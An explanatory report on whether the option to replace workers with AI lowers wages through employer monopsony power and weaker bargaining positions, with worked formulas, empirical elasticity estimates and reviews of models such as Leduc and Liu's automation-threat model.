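# AI automation, workers' bargaining power and wage floors

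## What are monopsony, bargaining power and outside options?

Workers' bargaining power is their ability to obtain a high wage, and artificial intelligence (AI) might reduce it even if no one loses a job. The argument is that an employer who could replace workers with AI needs them less and can therefore pay them less. This report uses "automation threat" to mean the effect on pay of automation that is possible but has not happened. Philip Lane, the chief economist of the European Central Bank, made a cautious version of the argument in Dublin in October 2026, as WinFuture's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026) reported.

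Whether the argument holds depends on where an employer's power over pay comes from, and economists have two standard accounts. In the monopsony account, the firm posts a wage that workers can take or leave, and it has power because some workers stay even when the wage is low. In the bargaining account, a worker and a firm divide the gain from working together, and each gets a larger share the less it needs the other.

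Both accounts depart from the introductory textbook model of a competitive market, in which the market sets the wage and a firm that paid 10 per cent less would eventually lose all its workers. *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets* (Naidu and Dube, 2024) traces to Milton Friedman the reassuring idea that the existence of other employers protects a worker from coercion by any one of them, but how well it does so is open to question.

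### A firm that posts its wage

Monopsony power is an employer's ability to pay workers less than their marginal product without losing all of them. The economist Joan Robinson introduced the word "monopsony", roughly "single buyer", in 1933. The word is misleading, because a firm can have power over pay even with many other employers around it, and a very large employer may have little if its workers see other jobs as close substitutes. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) therefore defines monopsony power by the labour supply elasticity to the firm, ε, rather than by the number of employers. This elasticity is the percentage change in a firm's workforce when it alone changes its wage by one per cent. If ε is 2, a firm that cuts pay by 10 per cent loses about 20 per cent of its workers. In a perfectly competitive market ε is infinite, and the lower it is, the more monopsony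 power the firm has.

Suppose such a firm must offer 10 + 0.1L dollars an hour to attract L workers. The first worker will accept a little over $10, but the 100th requires $20 and the 150th requires $25. The marginal revenue product, meaning the extra revenue the firm gets from one more worker, is 40 − 0.1L dollars an hour. It falls as the firm grows because the firm does the most valuable work first. If employers took the wage as given, they would hire until the revenue added by the last worker equaled the wage, which happens at 150 workers and $25 an hour.

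A firm that knows it sets the wage also counts how much a new hire would raise everyone else's pay. It has to pay everyone in the job the same, partly because it cannot tell who would have accepted less and partly because workers resent unequal pay for equal work. So if it has 100 workers at $20 an hour and wants one more, it must raise the wage to $20.10 for all of them. The new worker costs $20.10 an hour and the raises for the other 100 cost $10, for a total of $30.10. The new worker would add only $29.90 in revenue, so the firm does not hire. The hundredth worker cost $29.90 by the same calculation and added $30, so that hire was just worth making.

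This is why the marginal cost of a worker exceeds the wage. The payroll is (10 + 0.1L) × L, which grows by 10 + 0.2L with each additional worker, so marginal cost rises twice as fast as the wage. The monopsonist hires until marginal cost equals what the last worker adds, 40 − 0.1L. It employs 100 people at a wage of $20, although the last one adds $30.

| | Employers take the wage as given | Monopsonist |
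|---|---|---|
| Workers employed | 150 | 100 |
| Hourly wage | $25 | $20 |
| Revenue added by the last worker | $25 | $30 |
| Revenue left after wages, per hour | $1,125 | $1,500 |
| Total worker rent, per hour | $1,125 | $500 |

Worker rent is pay above the least a worker would accept for the job. At $20 an hour, the hundredth worker earns no rent, while the first earns nearly $10. Moving from the competitive outcome to the monopsony one, workers lose $625 an hour in rent, but the firm gains only $375. The other $250 is lost because the firm doesn't hire fifty people who would have worked for less than their work was worth.

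The gap between $20 and $30 follows a general rule. One more worker raises revenue by the marginal revenue product (MRP). The same worker raises the payroll by the wage w plus the raise that everyone else gets, which is L × dw/dL. A firm that maximises profit hires until the two are equal:

MRP = w + L × dw/dL = w × (1 + (L/w) × dw/dL)

The expression (L/w) × dw/dL is the percentage by which the wage must rise to bring in one per cent more workers. That is just 1/ε. So MRP = w × (1 + 1/ε), and rearranging gives

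w = ε/(1+ε) × MRP

In the example, raising the $20 wage by one per cent, or twenty cents, attracts two more workers to a firm with a hundred. So ε is 2, and the wage is two-thirds of marginal revenue product, $20 out of $30. The share would be a half if ε were 1 and four-fifths if ε were 4.

The markdown is the gap between marginal revenue product and the wage. This report always expresses it as the wage's share of marginal revenue product, ε/(1+ε), where ε is the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, so a lower figure means a bigger gap. The literature does not use the term consistently. For a firm with ε = 2, the wage is two-thirds of marginal revenue product. Kline (2025), in *Labor Market Monopsony*, uses "markdown" for the remaining third and reports that Robinson called the two-thirds the exploitation index. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu divide the gap by the wage, which would make the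 same firm's markdown 50 per cent.

A firm may also have monopsony power without fully using it. It may face a low ε and still pay well because a law or workplace norm constrains it. Caldwell and colleagues cite research by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors on companies that brought in managers with business-school degrees. Wages fell, quits and profits rose, and productivity did not change. On their reading, the companies already had the power, but earlier managers had not used it. The formula above therefore gives the wage at a firm that uses its power fully and has no other concerns. Real firms often have other concerns, such as whether badly paid staff will work hard.

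### Where monopsony power comes from

If a firm cuts its wage and most of its workers stay, something must be keeping them. Economists usually name three things.

Monopsony can arise because there are few employers. In a company town, a worker who quits has to move away or go without work. Company towns are rare, and Naidu and Dube note that monopsony would not be widespread if this were its only source. But recent research has found that local labour markets are more concentrated than readers might expect.

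Search frictions are the second source. Looking for a job takes time and money, and many vacancies spread only by word of mouth, so a worker knows of only a handful of jobs at any moment. A firm that pays a little less than its rivals loses only the workers who have heard of something better, and it can keep paying less as long as workers are slow to learn of better jobs.

The last source of wage-setting power is that workers differ in how much they value a job's features, such as the commute, the hours, the supervisor and the coworkers. This can give firms power over wages even when there are many employers and workers are well informed about them. Someone who lives near a warehouse will accept a pay cut that would make a colleague from across town leave for a competitor. Caldwell and colleagues think these differences are probably the largest of the three sources. Card (2022), in *Who Set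 Your Wage?*, saw growing agreement that firms have some power to set wages, but many open questions about where that power comes from.

### A worker and a firm that bargain

An outside option is what the worker or the employer gets if the two fail to agree. The worker's outside option, written b, may be another job, unemployment benefit or time at home. The employer's is the profit it could make from the position without this worker.

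Suppose a worker's outside option is worth $16 an hour and the worker would add $30 an hour in revenue. If the employer would make nothing from an empty position, the two create a joint gain of $14 an hour by agreeing. Any wage between $16 and $30 leaves both better off than no deal. The bargaining weight, β, is the share of the joint gain that goes to the worker. If β is one-half, the wage is $16 plus half of $14, or $23.

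Now suppose that a temp agency offers the firm an equally good substitute for $20 an hour. The firm can make $10 an hour without the worker, so the joint gain shrinks from $14 to $4. The same even split now produces a wage of $18. Writing v for what the employer would make without the worker, the general formula is

w = b + β × (MRP − b − v)

The wage fell by $5 because the employer gained a better outside option, even though the worker negotiated just as well and the employer never used the temp. If the worker had instead found another job worth $20 before the agency called, the wage would have risen from $23 to $25. Bargaining power therefore depends on both outside options as well as the bargaining weight, β, and it can change a great deal while β stays the same. An AI system that could do the job would enter the formula as the employer's outside option, just as the temp agency does.

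The two accounts are more closely related than they appear. Workers join a firm that posts wages if the wage exceeds their outside option, so a labour supply curve ranks workers by outside option, from lowest to highest. In the earlier example, the worker with a $16 outside option ranks sixtieth. Kline shows that for one family of supply curves, which includes the straight line used here, the posted wage has the same form as a bargained wage. The $20 wage in the example is halfway between $10 and $30, as if the firm had split the gain evenly with someone whose outside option was $10. But $10 is only the lowest outside option among the workers, and the firm pays them all $20. Someone who knew only the wage and the marginal revenue product could not tell whether the firm had posted the wage or bargained over it.

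Monopsony and weak bargaining power can affect employment differently. The firm that posts a single wage turns away fifty people whose work is worth more than the pay they ask for, because hiring them would mean raising everyone else's pay. A firm that negotiates separately with each worker has no such reason to turn people away. In the simplest bargaining models, it hires anyone when both sides would gain, so a weak bargaining position lowers workers' pay but doesn't reduce employment.

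Real workplaces have both posted wages and individual bargaining. Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2026), in *Bargaining and Inequality in the Labor Market*, surveyed 772 German firms and found that most were willing to bargain with individuals. But many workers do not negotiate even when they have another job offer, and for them the firm's first offer is in effect a posted wage.

### Two different claims about AI

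"AI weakens workers' bargaining power" and "AI raises monopsony power" are different claims. Bargaining power falls if AI improves the employer's outside option, worsens the worker's, or lowers the worker's share of the gain. The temp agency improved the employer's outside option without making any worker less ready to quit. Monopsony power rises only if ε falls, which means that a firm would lose fewer workers than before if it cut pay and other firms didn't. A researcher could test for a fall in ε by tracking quits, but that test could completely miss the temp agency's effect on bargaining power.

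The claims do overlap when AI worsens workers' prospects at other firms, because those prospects determine the supply curve. Even then, ε doesn't necessarily fall. Whether it does depends on whose prospects worsen and by how much.

Remedies can differ accordingly. Naidu and Dube list antitrust policy, a tight labour market, minimum wages and collective bargaining as remedies for monopsony power. Blocking a merger, or banning contracts that forbid workers to leave for a competitor, gives workers more employers to choose from. That raises ε and may raise b as well. It doesn't change v, because the employer and the rival firms that were supposed to bid for the worker can all still buy the same software. A measure that made replacement more expensive would lower v and leave ε roughly unchanged.

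The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* attributes slow wage growth to deliberate policy decisions rather than technology, and argues that the best AI policy is to strengthen workers' bargaining position. The bargaining formula supports this for outside options, since someone with a $25 job waiting elsewhere does not have to accept $18 because a temp is available. A larger bargaining weight, β, protects workers less. The agency's offer costs the $16 worker $2.50 an hour if β is one-quarter and $7.50 if it is three-quarters. The worker still ends up with a higher wage under the larger β, but loses more because there was more rent to lose.

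## How much power over pay do employers have?

*Monopsony Power in the Labor Market* (Azar and Marinescu, 2024) reviewed recent studies and found that workers are typically paid 67 to 87 cents for each dollar they add to the firm's revenue (their marginal revenue product). Estimates of the elasticity of labour supply to the firm mostly fell between 2 and 6.

Researchers can't observe marginal revenue product directly, so they have to estimate the gap between it and the wage. Some estimate ε from how workers respond to pay and convert it with the formula ε/(1+ε). Others count the employers in a local market, or estimate marginal revenue product from companies' accounts and compare it with the wage.

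### How workers respond to pay

Ihsaan Bassier, Arindrajit Dube and Suresh Naidu used Oregon payroll records from 2000 to 2017 to measure how much a firm's pay affects quits. Well-paid workers differ from badly paid ones in many ways besides pay, so they compared people who had started at the same firm and then moved to different ones, to see whether those who joined higher-paying firms stayed longer. Naidu and Dube report that quits were 20 to 30 per cent lower where pay was about 10 per cent higher.

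Higher pay also attracts recruits, but few datasets record job applicants, so researchers usually assume that recruitment responds to pay as strongly as quits do. In Oregon, a wage one per cent higher reduced departures by about 2.1 per cent. If it also raised recruitment by 2.1 per cent, the firm would eventually have 4.2 per cent more workers, so ε would be 4.2 and the wage would be 81 cents on the dollar. If recruitment did not respond at all, ε would be 2.1 and the same data would imply 68 cents.

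In an experiment, researchers can set pay at random and don't have to search for comparable workers. Dube, Jeff Jacobs, Naidu and Siddharth Suri studied Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Monopsony power seems unlikely there because the marketplace has thousands of workers and thousands of employers who are easy to find. Equitable Growth's *Wage and employment implications of U.S. labor market monopsony* describes how workers who had finished a simple task were offered more work at a randomly chosen rate. Raising the offer by 10 per cent increased acceptance by only about one per cent. The team's preferred estimate of ε, which also drew on ordinary platform data, was 0.096. That would put pay at 9 cents per dollar of marginal product.

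Employers on the platform probably don't keep 91 cents of every dollar. The formula assumes that they know how workers respond to pay and set it to maximise profit, but someone posting a batch of small tasks may pick a round number. Naidu and Dube found evidence of such mispricing in ordinary jobs and point out that it costs an employer little when ε is low. The experiment does show that easy access to many employers is not enough to make workers sensitive to pay.

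Experiments in other settings found larger responses. Sydnee Caldwell and Emily Oehlsen studied Uber drivers in Boston and Houston who received randomly assigned raises of 10 to 50 per cent for a week. Drivers who could switch to the rival platform Lyft had an elasticity of about 1.5, against 0.8 for those who could not. After adjusting for the new drivers a general raise would attract, Caldwell and Oehlsen put ε at about 2, which implies pay of 67 cents for each dollar of revenue a worker adds. In Mexico, a government programme randomly assigned each recruitment site one of two salaries for public-service jobs. The higher salary, a third above the lower one, attracted 26 per cent more applicants, and those offered it were more likely to take the job. Ernesto Dal Bó and co-authors estimated ε at 2.15.

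Workers hear about other jobs slowly, and a driver who ignores a one-week bonus might still change platforms if the difference lasted a year. Short-run elasticities therefore tend to understate long-run ones, which makes employers look more powerful than they are over a longer period. Davalos and Ernst (2021), in *How Has Labour Market Power Evolved?*, note that Alan Manning, who did much to revive the study of monopsony, thought some elasticity estimates from public employers' hiring were too low to be credible. But slow responses give firms some real power, because even if every underpaid worker would eventually leave, the firm profits until they do.

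### Counting employers

Another approach is to ask how many employers compete for the same workers. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each employer's percentage share of jobs or vacancies. A market with one employer scores 10,000, and a market with ten employers of equal size scores 1,000. José Azar, Ioana Marinescu and Marshall Steinbaum used online job advertisements to calculate the index for about 8,000 local markets in the United States, each an occupation within a commuting area. Markets with a higher index had lower posted wages. Efraim Benmelech and co-authors, using census data, found an average index of 2,300, equivalent to four or five employers of equal size.

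Getting from the index to a wage requires another number. In the standard model of a market with a few large employers, the average gap between marginal revenue product and the wage, divided by the wage, is

(MRP − w)/w = HHI/η

Here HHI is the index on a scale from 0 to 1, and η is the elasticity of labour supply to the whole market, which measures how many more people would do this work in this area if all its employers raised pay. Azar and Marinescu report estimates of η from 0.5 to 5. With an index of 0.23, the wage is 68 cents on the dollar at the low end of that range and 96 cents at the high end, so the same level of concentration can mean a great deal of monopsony power or very little.

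Concentration can also rise for reasons that are good for workers, such as when one employer becomes much more productive and hires more people at higher wages. Mergers offer a better test because they can change concentration suddenly. Elena Prager and Matt Schmitt found that when hospital mergers greatly increased local concentration, wage growth for staff with specialised skills fell by more than a quarter. Mergers between hospitals in different areas had no such effect, so cost-cutting by the new owners is an unlikely explanation. David Arnold found that, across all US industries, mergers with a large effect on concentration cut earnings by more than 2 per cent. His estimates imply a wage of about 95 cents on the dollar, which is much closer to the competitive outcome than most other methods suggest.

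### Comparing pay with output

*Monopsony in the US Labor Market* (Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein, 2022) uses census records on American factories to estimate marginal revenue product itself. Its method compares labour with materials such as steel. A firm that can buy as much steel as it likes at the market price will keep buying until another dollar's worth adds only a dollar of revenue. If the firm has power over its selling prices, the shares of revenue that go to steel and to wages both shrink relative to what those inputs contribute to output. If the wage share shrinks by more than the steel share, the firm must also have power over pay.

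Suppose that one per cent more materials raises a factory's output by 0.6 per cent, and that materials cost 50 per cent of revenue. The ratio of contribution to cost is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. If one per cent more labour raises output by 0.36 per cent and wages are 20 per cent of revenue, the ratio for labour is 0.36/0.2, or 1.8. Dividing 1.8 by 1.2 removes the effect of the factory's power over prices and leaves 1.5. A worker therefore adds $1.50 for each dollar of pay, so the wage is 67 per cent of what the worker adds, as in the earlier example of the firm that paid $20 to workers whose work was worth $30.

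Yeh and colleagues found that workers' marginal revenue product was 1.53 times their pay at the average factory between 1976 and 2014, which means they were paid 65 cents per dollar of marginal revenue product. Banerjee (2022) reports in *Measuring Employers' Market Power* that the figure was under 40 cents in petleum refining and in computers and electronics, although most of the variation was between factories in the same industry. Larger factories had larger gaps between pay and marginal revenue product. Local concentration was only weakly related to this gap, which is another reason to doubt that concentration is a good proxy for employers' power over pay.

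This method compares actual pay with estimated output, so it need not assume that firms use all the power they have. It does assume that firms buy materials freely at a given price. It also depends on the equation researchers choose to relate inputs to output, which they usually have to fit to revenue because few datasets record physical quantities. Steve Bond and co-authors argued that revenue data cannot reveal power over prices at all. Yeh and colleagues replied that the resulting bias affects the ratios for labour and materials alike, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. Even so, the results are sensitive to specification. A July 2019 draft, *Monopsony and Concentration in the Labor Market*, put the average gap at 78 per cent of the wage, equivalent to pay of 56 cents on the dollar. The December 2019 draft put it at 53 per cent, or 65 cents.

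### Why the estimates disagree

*Monopsony in Labor Markets* (Sokolova and Sorensen, 2021) collected 1,320 estimates of ε from 53 studies. Most were "direct" estimates, which measure how quits, recruitment or employment respond to a difference in pay. According to the 2020 working paper, their median was 1.4, or 58 cents on the dollar. The other 180 were "inverse" estimates, which measure how much more a firm pays if it employs more people. Their median corresponded to an ε of about 14, or 93 cents.

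Part of the disagreement comes from a statistical problem. Suppose a new railway station makes a firm easier to reach. More people want to work there at the same wage, so the firm grows without paying more. An inverse study that doesn't account for the station will overestimate ε, because the firm will seem able to attract many workers with almost no increase in pay. Studies that isolate a change in the firm's demand for labour avoid this problem. Among studies with such safeguards, the difference between inverse and quit-based estimates was smaller but did not disappear.

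The two methods may also measure different things. Lee Tucker has suggested that inverse estimates measure a firm's power over new recruits, whereas estimates based on quits measure its power over existing workers who have learned skills that other firms don't need. Sokolova and Sorensen suggest that laws, unions and other institutions may also prevent firms from using all the power implied by the quit-based estimates.

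Selective reporting distorts the literature too. A negative ε would mean that a firm loses workers by paying more, which makes little sense, so researchers who get that result are likely to change their model or leave it out. But if the true value is small, chance should produce some negative estimates, and Sokolova and Sorensen found far too few. Leaving out low estimates raises the average, which makes employers appear to have less power over pay than they do.

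Sokolova and Sorensen's "best practice" estimates for quit-based studies, which correct for selective reporting, are therefore surprisingly high, at 5.7 to 7.2, or 85 to 88 cents on the dollar. One reason is that they are averages, which a few large values pull well above the median. Another is that Sokolova and Sorensen include publication in a leading journal as part of best practice, and such journals publish higher estimates. In their main model, that feature alone adds about 3.6 to ε. Without it, the estimate would fall from 7.1 to about 3.6, or 78 cents. The 95 per cent confidence interval around 7.1 is also wide, running from 64 to 93 cents. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025) repeats the 88-cent figure as strong evidence of monopsony power, but it is better to treat the figure as one plausible value in a wide range.

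Workers' share of national income provides a check on the lowest estimates. Kline points out that many estimates imply implausibly high profits. Azar and Marinescu illustrate this with a simple model in which workers would receive 70 per cent of national income if all markets were competitive. With an ε of 5 and moderate power over prices, workers receive 50 per cent. The actual share in the United States has been between 56 and 64 per cent since 2000. With the median direct estimate of 1.4, the same model gives 35 per cent, which is far too low. Kline thinks hiring costs and elasticities that vary with the wage could explain some of the discrepancy. Until someone shows that they do, values around 80 cents or higher are more plausible for the typical American worker than values around 58.

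### Which workers face the most monopsony power?

Low-paid workers seem likely to face more monopsony power than other workers, since their quits responded less to pay in the Oregon data. Women may also face more than men. Sokolova and Sorensen's best-practice figures are 86 cents for women and 89 for men, but the difference is not statistically reliable, and Davalos and Ernst found the reverse in the United States. Studies of nurses and teachers, who often have few possible employers nearby, also tend to find low elasticities.

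High pay does not protect workers from monopsony power. The elasticities below come from Azar and Marinescu's review and are converted to cents with the formula. The studies used different methods, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Workers | ε | Wage per dollar of marginal revenue product |
|---|---|---|
| US university teachers off the tenure track | 28.6 | 97 cents |
| US assistant professors | 7.7 | 89 cents |
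| US associate professors | 3.0 | 75 cents |
| US full professors | 1.8 | 64 cents |
| Engineers seeking work in San Francisco | 3.6–5.7 | 78–85 cents |
| US construction workers | 4.1 | 80 cents |
| Colombian factory workers | 2.5 | 71 cents |

The comparison among professors is the most instructive because a single study, by Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, covers all four groups. The most senior faculty face the most monopsony power, and the teachers at the bottom, whose jobs are insecure, face almost none. A full professor may have a specialised field, a settled family and few equivalent posts to move to. Workers with a low ε can still be well paid. The engineers held high-wage jobs even though their employers paid them, on average, about $31,600 a year less than they were worth.

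This matters for AI because office and professional workers do many of the tasks that AI can perform. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) ranked British jobs by how far generative AI could do or assist with their tasks. Higher managerial, professional and technical workers were on average at the 69th percentile, and the group that includes clerical workers was at the 65th. Machine operators, elementary workers and customer service staff were at the 14th. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rated American occupations by how feasible it would be to train AI to do their tasks through reinforcement learning, in which AI learns from feedback on its attempts. By this measure, exposure was lowest in the bottom wage decile and highest in the eighth, and it was higher for mid-level staff than for new entrants or executives.

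It is unclear whether employers have the most power over the workers most exposed to AI. Ronald Bachmann and co-authors, whom Davalos and Ernst quote, found more monopsony power over people doing non-routine cognitive work than over those doing routine or manual work. They attributed the difference to skills that are useful mainly in one job and to features of the work other than pay. This fits the evidence on professors, but fits less easily with the Oregon finding about low-paid workers or the San Francisco evidence, in which engineers look much like construction workers. Employers clearly have some monopsony power over professionals, but it is not clear that they have more than they do over other workers. The question is even harder to answer for clerical workers, who are highly exposed to AI but often have skills that many employers can use.

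### Has employer power risen, or has worker power declined?

In American manufacturing, Yeh and colleagues found that employers' power over pay fell from the late 1970s to the early 2000s and then rose sharply. *Price Markups or Wage Markdowns?* (Ren and Zhang, 2025) also used census data and found that firms' labour market power had nearly doubled while their power over prices had stayed about the same. Davalos and Ernst estimated that employers' power rose gradually across the American labour market during the 2010s.

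Other evidence is less clear. Sokolova and Sorensen found no reliable trend in ε across studies. After the pandemic, employers of low-paid workers lost some of their power. Naidu and Dube describe research with David Autor and Annie McGrew showing that workers without a college degree became much more likely to leave low-paying employers when jobs were plentiful. The ratio of high to low wages fell, reversing about 40 per cent of its increase since 1980.

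Rising monopsony power is also a poor explanation for the fall in labour's share of manufacturing revenue before 2002. Banerjee notes that this share fell throughout the period that Yeh and colleagues studied, including the two decades when employers' measured power was falling, so something else must have been reducing it. One candidate is that workers became less able to obtain high wages, which could happen even if firms' monopsony power did not increase. The economists Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers proposed this "declining worker power hypothesis" in 2020.

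The two explanations are difficult to separate with data on wages and output. Suppose a union contract once fixed the wage at $23 at the firm in the earlier example. The firm would hire all 130 people willing to work at that wage, because the last one adds $27 and hiring that person does not raise anyone else's pay. The wage is then 85 per cent of marginal revenue product. If the union disappears, the firm cuts the wage to $20 and employs 100 people, and the share falls to 67 per cent. A production-function study would show a large increase in employer power, although the firm always had this power and the union had stopped it from using it. Workers' willingness to leave has not changed at any given wage, and ε has risen slightly, from about 1.8 at the old wage to 2 at the new one.

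In *Losing Leverage* (2023), the law professor Cynthia Estlund argues that workers lost power because employers found more ways to replace them. Since the 1970s, large companies have moved cleaning, security, manufacturing and other work to contractors, sent jobs abroad, and automated tasks. These options can weaken workers even when a firm never uses them. Estlund compares this to how the possibility of a union can lead a non-union firm to raise pay. She offers her argument as a hypothesis and does not test it.

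## Can the option of using AI lower pay before any job is lost?

The bargaining formula gives Estlund's hypothesis a precise form once an AI system takes the place of the temp agency. Suppose a worker brings in $40 an hour, written y, and has an outside option, b, of $15. The bargaining weight, β, is 0.4. If the employer would make nothing from the position without the worker, the joint gain is $25 and the wage is

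w = b + β(y − b) = 15 + 0.4 × 25 = $25

The employer keeps the other $15.

Now suppose AI could do the same work at an effective cost, c, of $30 an hour, including supervision and the correction of errors. The employer could make y − c, or $10, without the worker. Subtracting this from the joint gain of y − b leaves c − b to share, so the wage is

w = b + β(c − b)

At c = $30, the wage is $15 + 0.4 × $15 = $21. At c = $20, it is $17. If c falls below $15, AI costs less than the lowest wage the worker would accept, so the employer automates the job.

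Pay in this formula now depends on the cost of AI instead of the worker's output. If better equipment raised both the worker's and the AI's output to $50 an hour, the wage would stay at $21, whereas without AI it would have risen to $29. A worker who improves in a way that AI can't match still earns more, because the shortfall in the AI's work raises the effective cost of using it.

In this formula, AI can lower pay even if it costs more than the worker. If AI costs $30 an hour, the wage still falls by $4 from the original $25. If it costs $20 an hour, the worker keeps the job only by accepting a pay cut, because the employer would replace someone who insisted on $25 but not someone who accepts $17. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a theoretical paper on excessive automation, describes what could happen if wages fell across the economy. Lower wages make further automation less attractive, but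 once they approach the cost of AI, even people with jobs earn so little that consumer spending collapses anyway. Wages fall in that model because automation elsewhere has left more people looking for work, whereas the bargaining formula lowers pay without any layoffs.

### Would the employer carry out the threat?

If an employer threatens to replace a worker with the $30 AI, the worker has little reason to accept a pay cut to prevent it, because the employer would make less money by carrying out the threat. It makes $15 an hour when it pays the worker $25, and would make $10 with AI.

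This answer follows from what game theorists call the outside option principle. A fallback changes the bargain only if one side would do better by using it than by accepting the deal they would otherwise reach. If AI costs $30, it therefore has no effect, and the wage stays at $25. But if AI costs $20, the employer could make $20 without the worker. To keep the job, the worker must leave the employer at least that much, so the wage falls to $20.

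| Effective AI cost per hour | Wage in the Nash formula | Wage under the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
| $40 or more | $25 | $25 |
| $30 | $21 | $25 |
| $25 | $19 | $25 |
| $20 | $17 | $20 |
| $15 | $15 | $15 |
| Below $15 | Job automated | Job automated |

The columns differ in how pay changes as AI gets cheaper. In the Nash formula, pay starts to fall as soon as AI costs less than the worker's output, and it falls 40 cents for every dollar drop in the price of AI. Under the outside option principle, pay stays the same until AI costs less than the current wage, then falls dollar for dollar. A researcher who studied pay when AI cost $30 could therefore find no effect and learn very little about what would happen at $20.

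Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that the right formula depends on why the two sides want to settle. Applied to pay, their models have a worker and an employer take turns making offers. If they settle because delay is costly, the wage depends on what each receives during the talks, and an outside option only sets the least that side will accept. The right-hand column assumes this, with the worker living on $15 an hour during the dispute and the employer earning nothing from the position. If they settle because the talks might collapse for good, the wage depends on what each would get after a collapse. The employer would then be using AI, so the cost of AI belongs in the formula even when AI costs more than the worker.

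Real pay negotiations have elements of both collapse and delay. Holding out for more resembles a collapse for a job applicant, who may never hear from the firm again. An employee who is refused a raise usually keeps working at the old wage, which is more like a delay. If these comparisons hold, an AI system that still costs more than a worker should hold down starting pay more than the pay of existing staff.

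The outside option principle has some laboratory support. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) found that it did well at predicting the bargains people struck, compared with the usual method of putting outside options straight into the Nash formula. But people in a laboratory know exactly what the other side could get elsewhere. An employee rarely knows what AI would cost the firm, and the employer may not know either, so bluffing plays a role that neither approach allows for.

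### How quickly could the employer switch?

In a 1984 paper, Avner Shaked and John Sutton modelled a firm that could turn to another worker only after a delay. If the firm could switch at once, the wage fell to the least a worker would accept. The longer the delay, the closer the wage came to what the firm and its current worker would agree on if no one else were available.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose the worker would otherwise stay for two years, and switching to the $20 AI would leave the work undone for six months. The employer would make nothing for six months and $20 an hour for the other eighteen, an average of $15. It already makes $15 when it pays the worker $25, so under the outside option principle the threat to switch does not lower the wage. With a three-month delay, the average rises to $17.50 and the wage falls to $22.50. Under the Nash formula, the worker gets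 only $19 even with the six-month delay, compared with $17 if the switch were instant.

Replacing workers with machines can take a long time. In 2018 Tesla spent months trying to raise production of its Model 3 car through heavy automation, then hired thousands of people because the robots had proved harder to install and adapt than expected. Software takes less time to install than a production line, but a firm still has to connect it to its own records, check its output and decide who is responsible for mistakes. An employer can do much of this in advance by testing AI on a job while the worker is still doing it. Then no output is lost in the switch, and the threat to replace the worker becomes credible before the next pay review.

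*There Is Power in General Equilibrium* (Jacobo, 2023) builds delays of this kind into a model of the whole American economy. Pay in the model depends on whether the worker is likely to find a new job before the firm finds a new worker. Anything that makes it harder for workers to move, such as a contract that bars them from joining a competitor, lowers wages. Jacobo concludes that the rise and later fall of worker power was probably the main structural change behind postwar trends in profits, unemployment and labour's share of income, and that automation also contributed to the fall in labour's share. The estimates of worker power broadly match the history of unions and minimum wages, but they come from the model's own equations, so the result is one possible explanation of the trends and not a test of the theory.

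### A model of the automation threat

The fullest model of the automation threat is about business cycles. Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, wanted to know why American wages had grown so slowly when unemployment was so low. *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (Leduc and Liu, 2019) explains that in traditional models with competitive labour markets, technology that makes workers more productive also raises their pay. In the alternative model they present in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2024), the option to automate improves the firm's fallback in wage bargaining, especially when the economy is booming.

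In the model, a firm with an unfilled position draws a random cost of automating it each quarter. The firm compares this cost with the benefit, which is the value of an automated position minus the value of keeping the vacancy open. If the cost is lower, it installs a robot and withdraws the vacancy. Otherwise it advertises for a worker, and if it finds one, the two bargain over the wage. A firm that finds no one keeps the vacancy and draws a new automation cost the next quarter. Leaving out the discounting of future income, the value of an open vacancy is

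V = −k + qJ + (1 − q) × [a(A − x) + (1 − a)V′]

Here k is the cost of advertising, q is the chance of finding a worker and J is the value of a filled job. If the firm finds no one, it automates with probability a and gets an automated position worth A, at an average cost of x. With probability 1 − a it still has an open vacancy, now worth V′.

V is the employer's fallback in wage talks, because a firm that fails to agree with an applicant still has the vacancy. Under the Nash formula, the worker's gain from the job is β/(1 − β) times the firm's gain, J − V. When automation gets cheaper or more productive, V rises and puts downward pressure on the wage, even at firms that go on to hire people. In an early draft, *Robots or Workers?* (Leduc and Liu, 2019), firms in a typical quarter automated about 10 per cent of the positions they could have automated, so in most wage talks the firm could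 have automated the job but did not.

In an ordinary boom, firms compete for scarce workers and pay goes up. In this model, a boom also makes robots more valuable, so more firms would automate if they failed to hire. This makes a vacancy worth more, and wages rise by less than they otherwise would. But when vacancies are worth more, firms also create more of them, and some go to people. The threat of automation can therefore reduce unemployment in a boom while holding down pay.

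This job-creating effect depends on jobs lasting a long time. In a later draft of *Robots or Workers?* (Leduc and Liu, 2020), better robots reduced unemployment when about 10 per cent of jobs ended each quarter. When half of jobs ended each quarter and advertising a job was cheaper, better robots increased unemployment, because the option to automate a position later mattered less to a firm deciding whether to open it now.

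The 2020 draft also compared the threat of automation with a loss of bargaining weight. Leduc and Liu removed changes in automation from the model and halved workers' bargaining weight, β, from 0.5 to 0.25. They then simulated a boom that began because households and firms put more value on future income. Wages rose, whereas in the full model they fell slightly, and unemployment responded much less. A better fallback for employers and a lower bargaining weight can both reduce pay, but they imply different patterns in wages and unemployment.

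### How strong is the evidence for the model?

Leduc and Liu fitted the model to quarterly American data on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity. They judged the importance of automation using the ratio of fluctuations in vacancies per unemployed person to fluctuations in wages. In the 2020 draft this ratio was about 39, and it fell below 10 without changes in automation, a drop of three-quarters. The revised paper kept the mechanism, but Progress.org's summary of *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, which covers the February 2023 version, gives a drop of 36 per cent, about half the earlier estimate.

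The 2020 draft also estimated that automation had reduced cumulative real wage growth between 2013 and 2018 by roughly 10 per cent, and had lowered unemployment by an average of 2.5 percentage points. Both estimates come from using the model to simulate what would have happened without automation. They are no more reliable than the 39 figure, and probably less so, because a 2.5-point reduction would be a very large effect for a technology that few people at the time credited with creating jobs.

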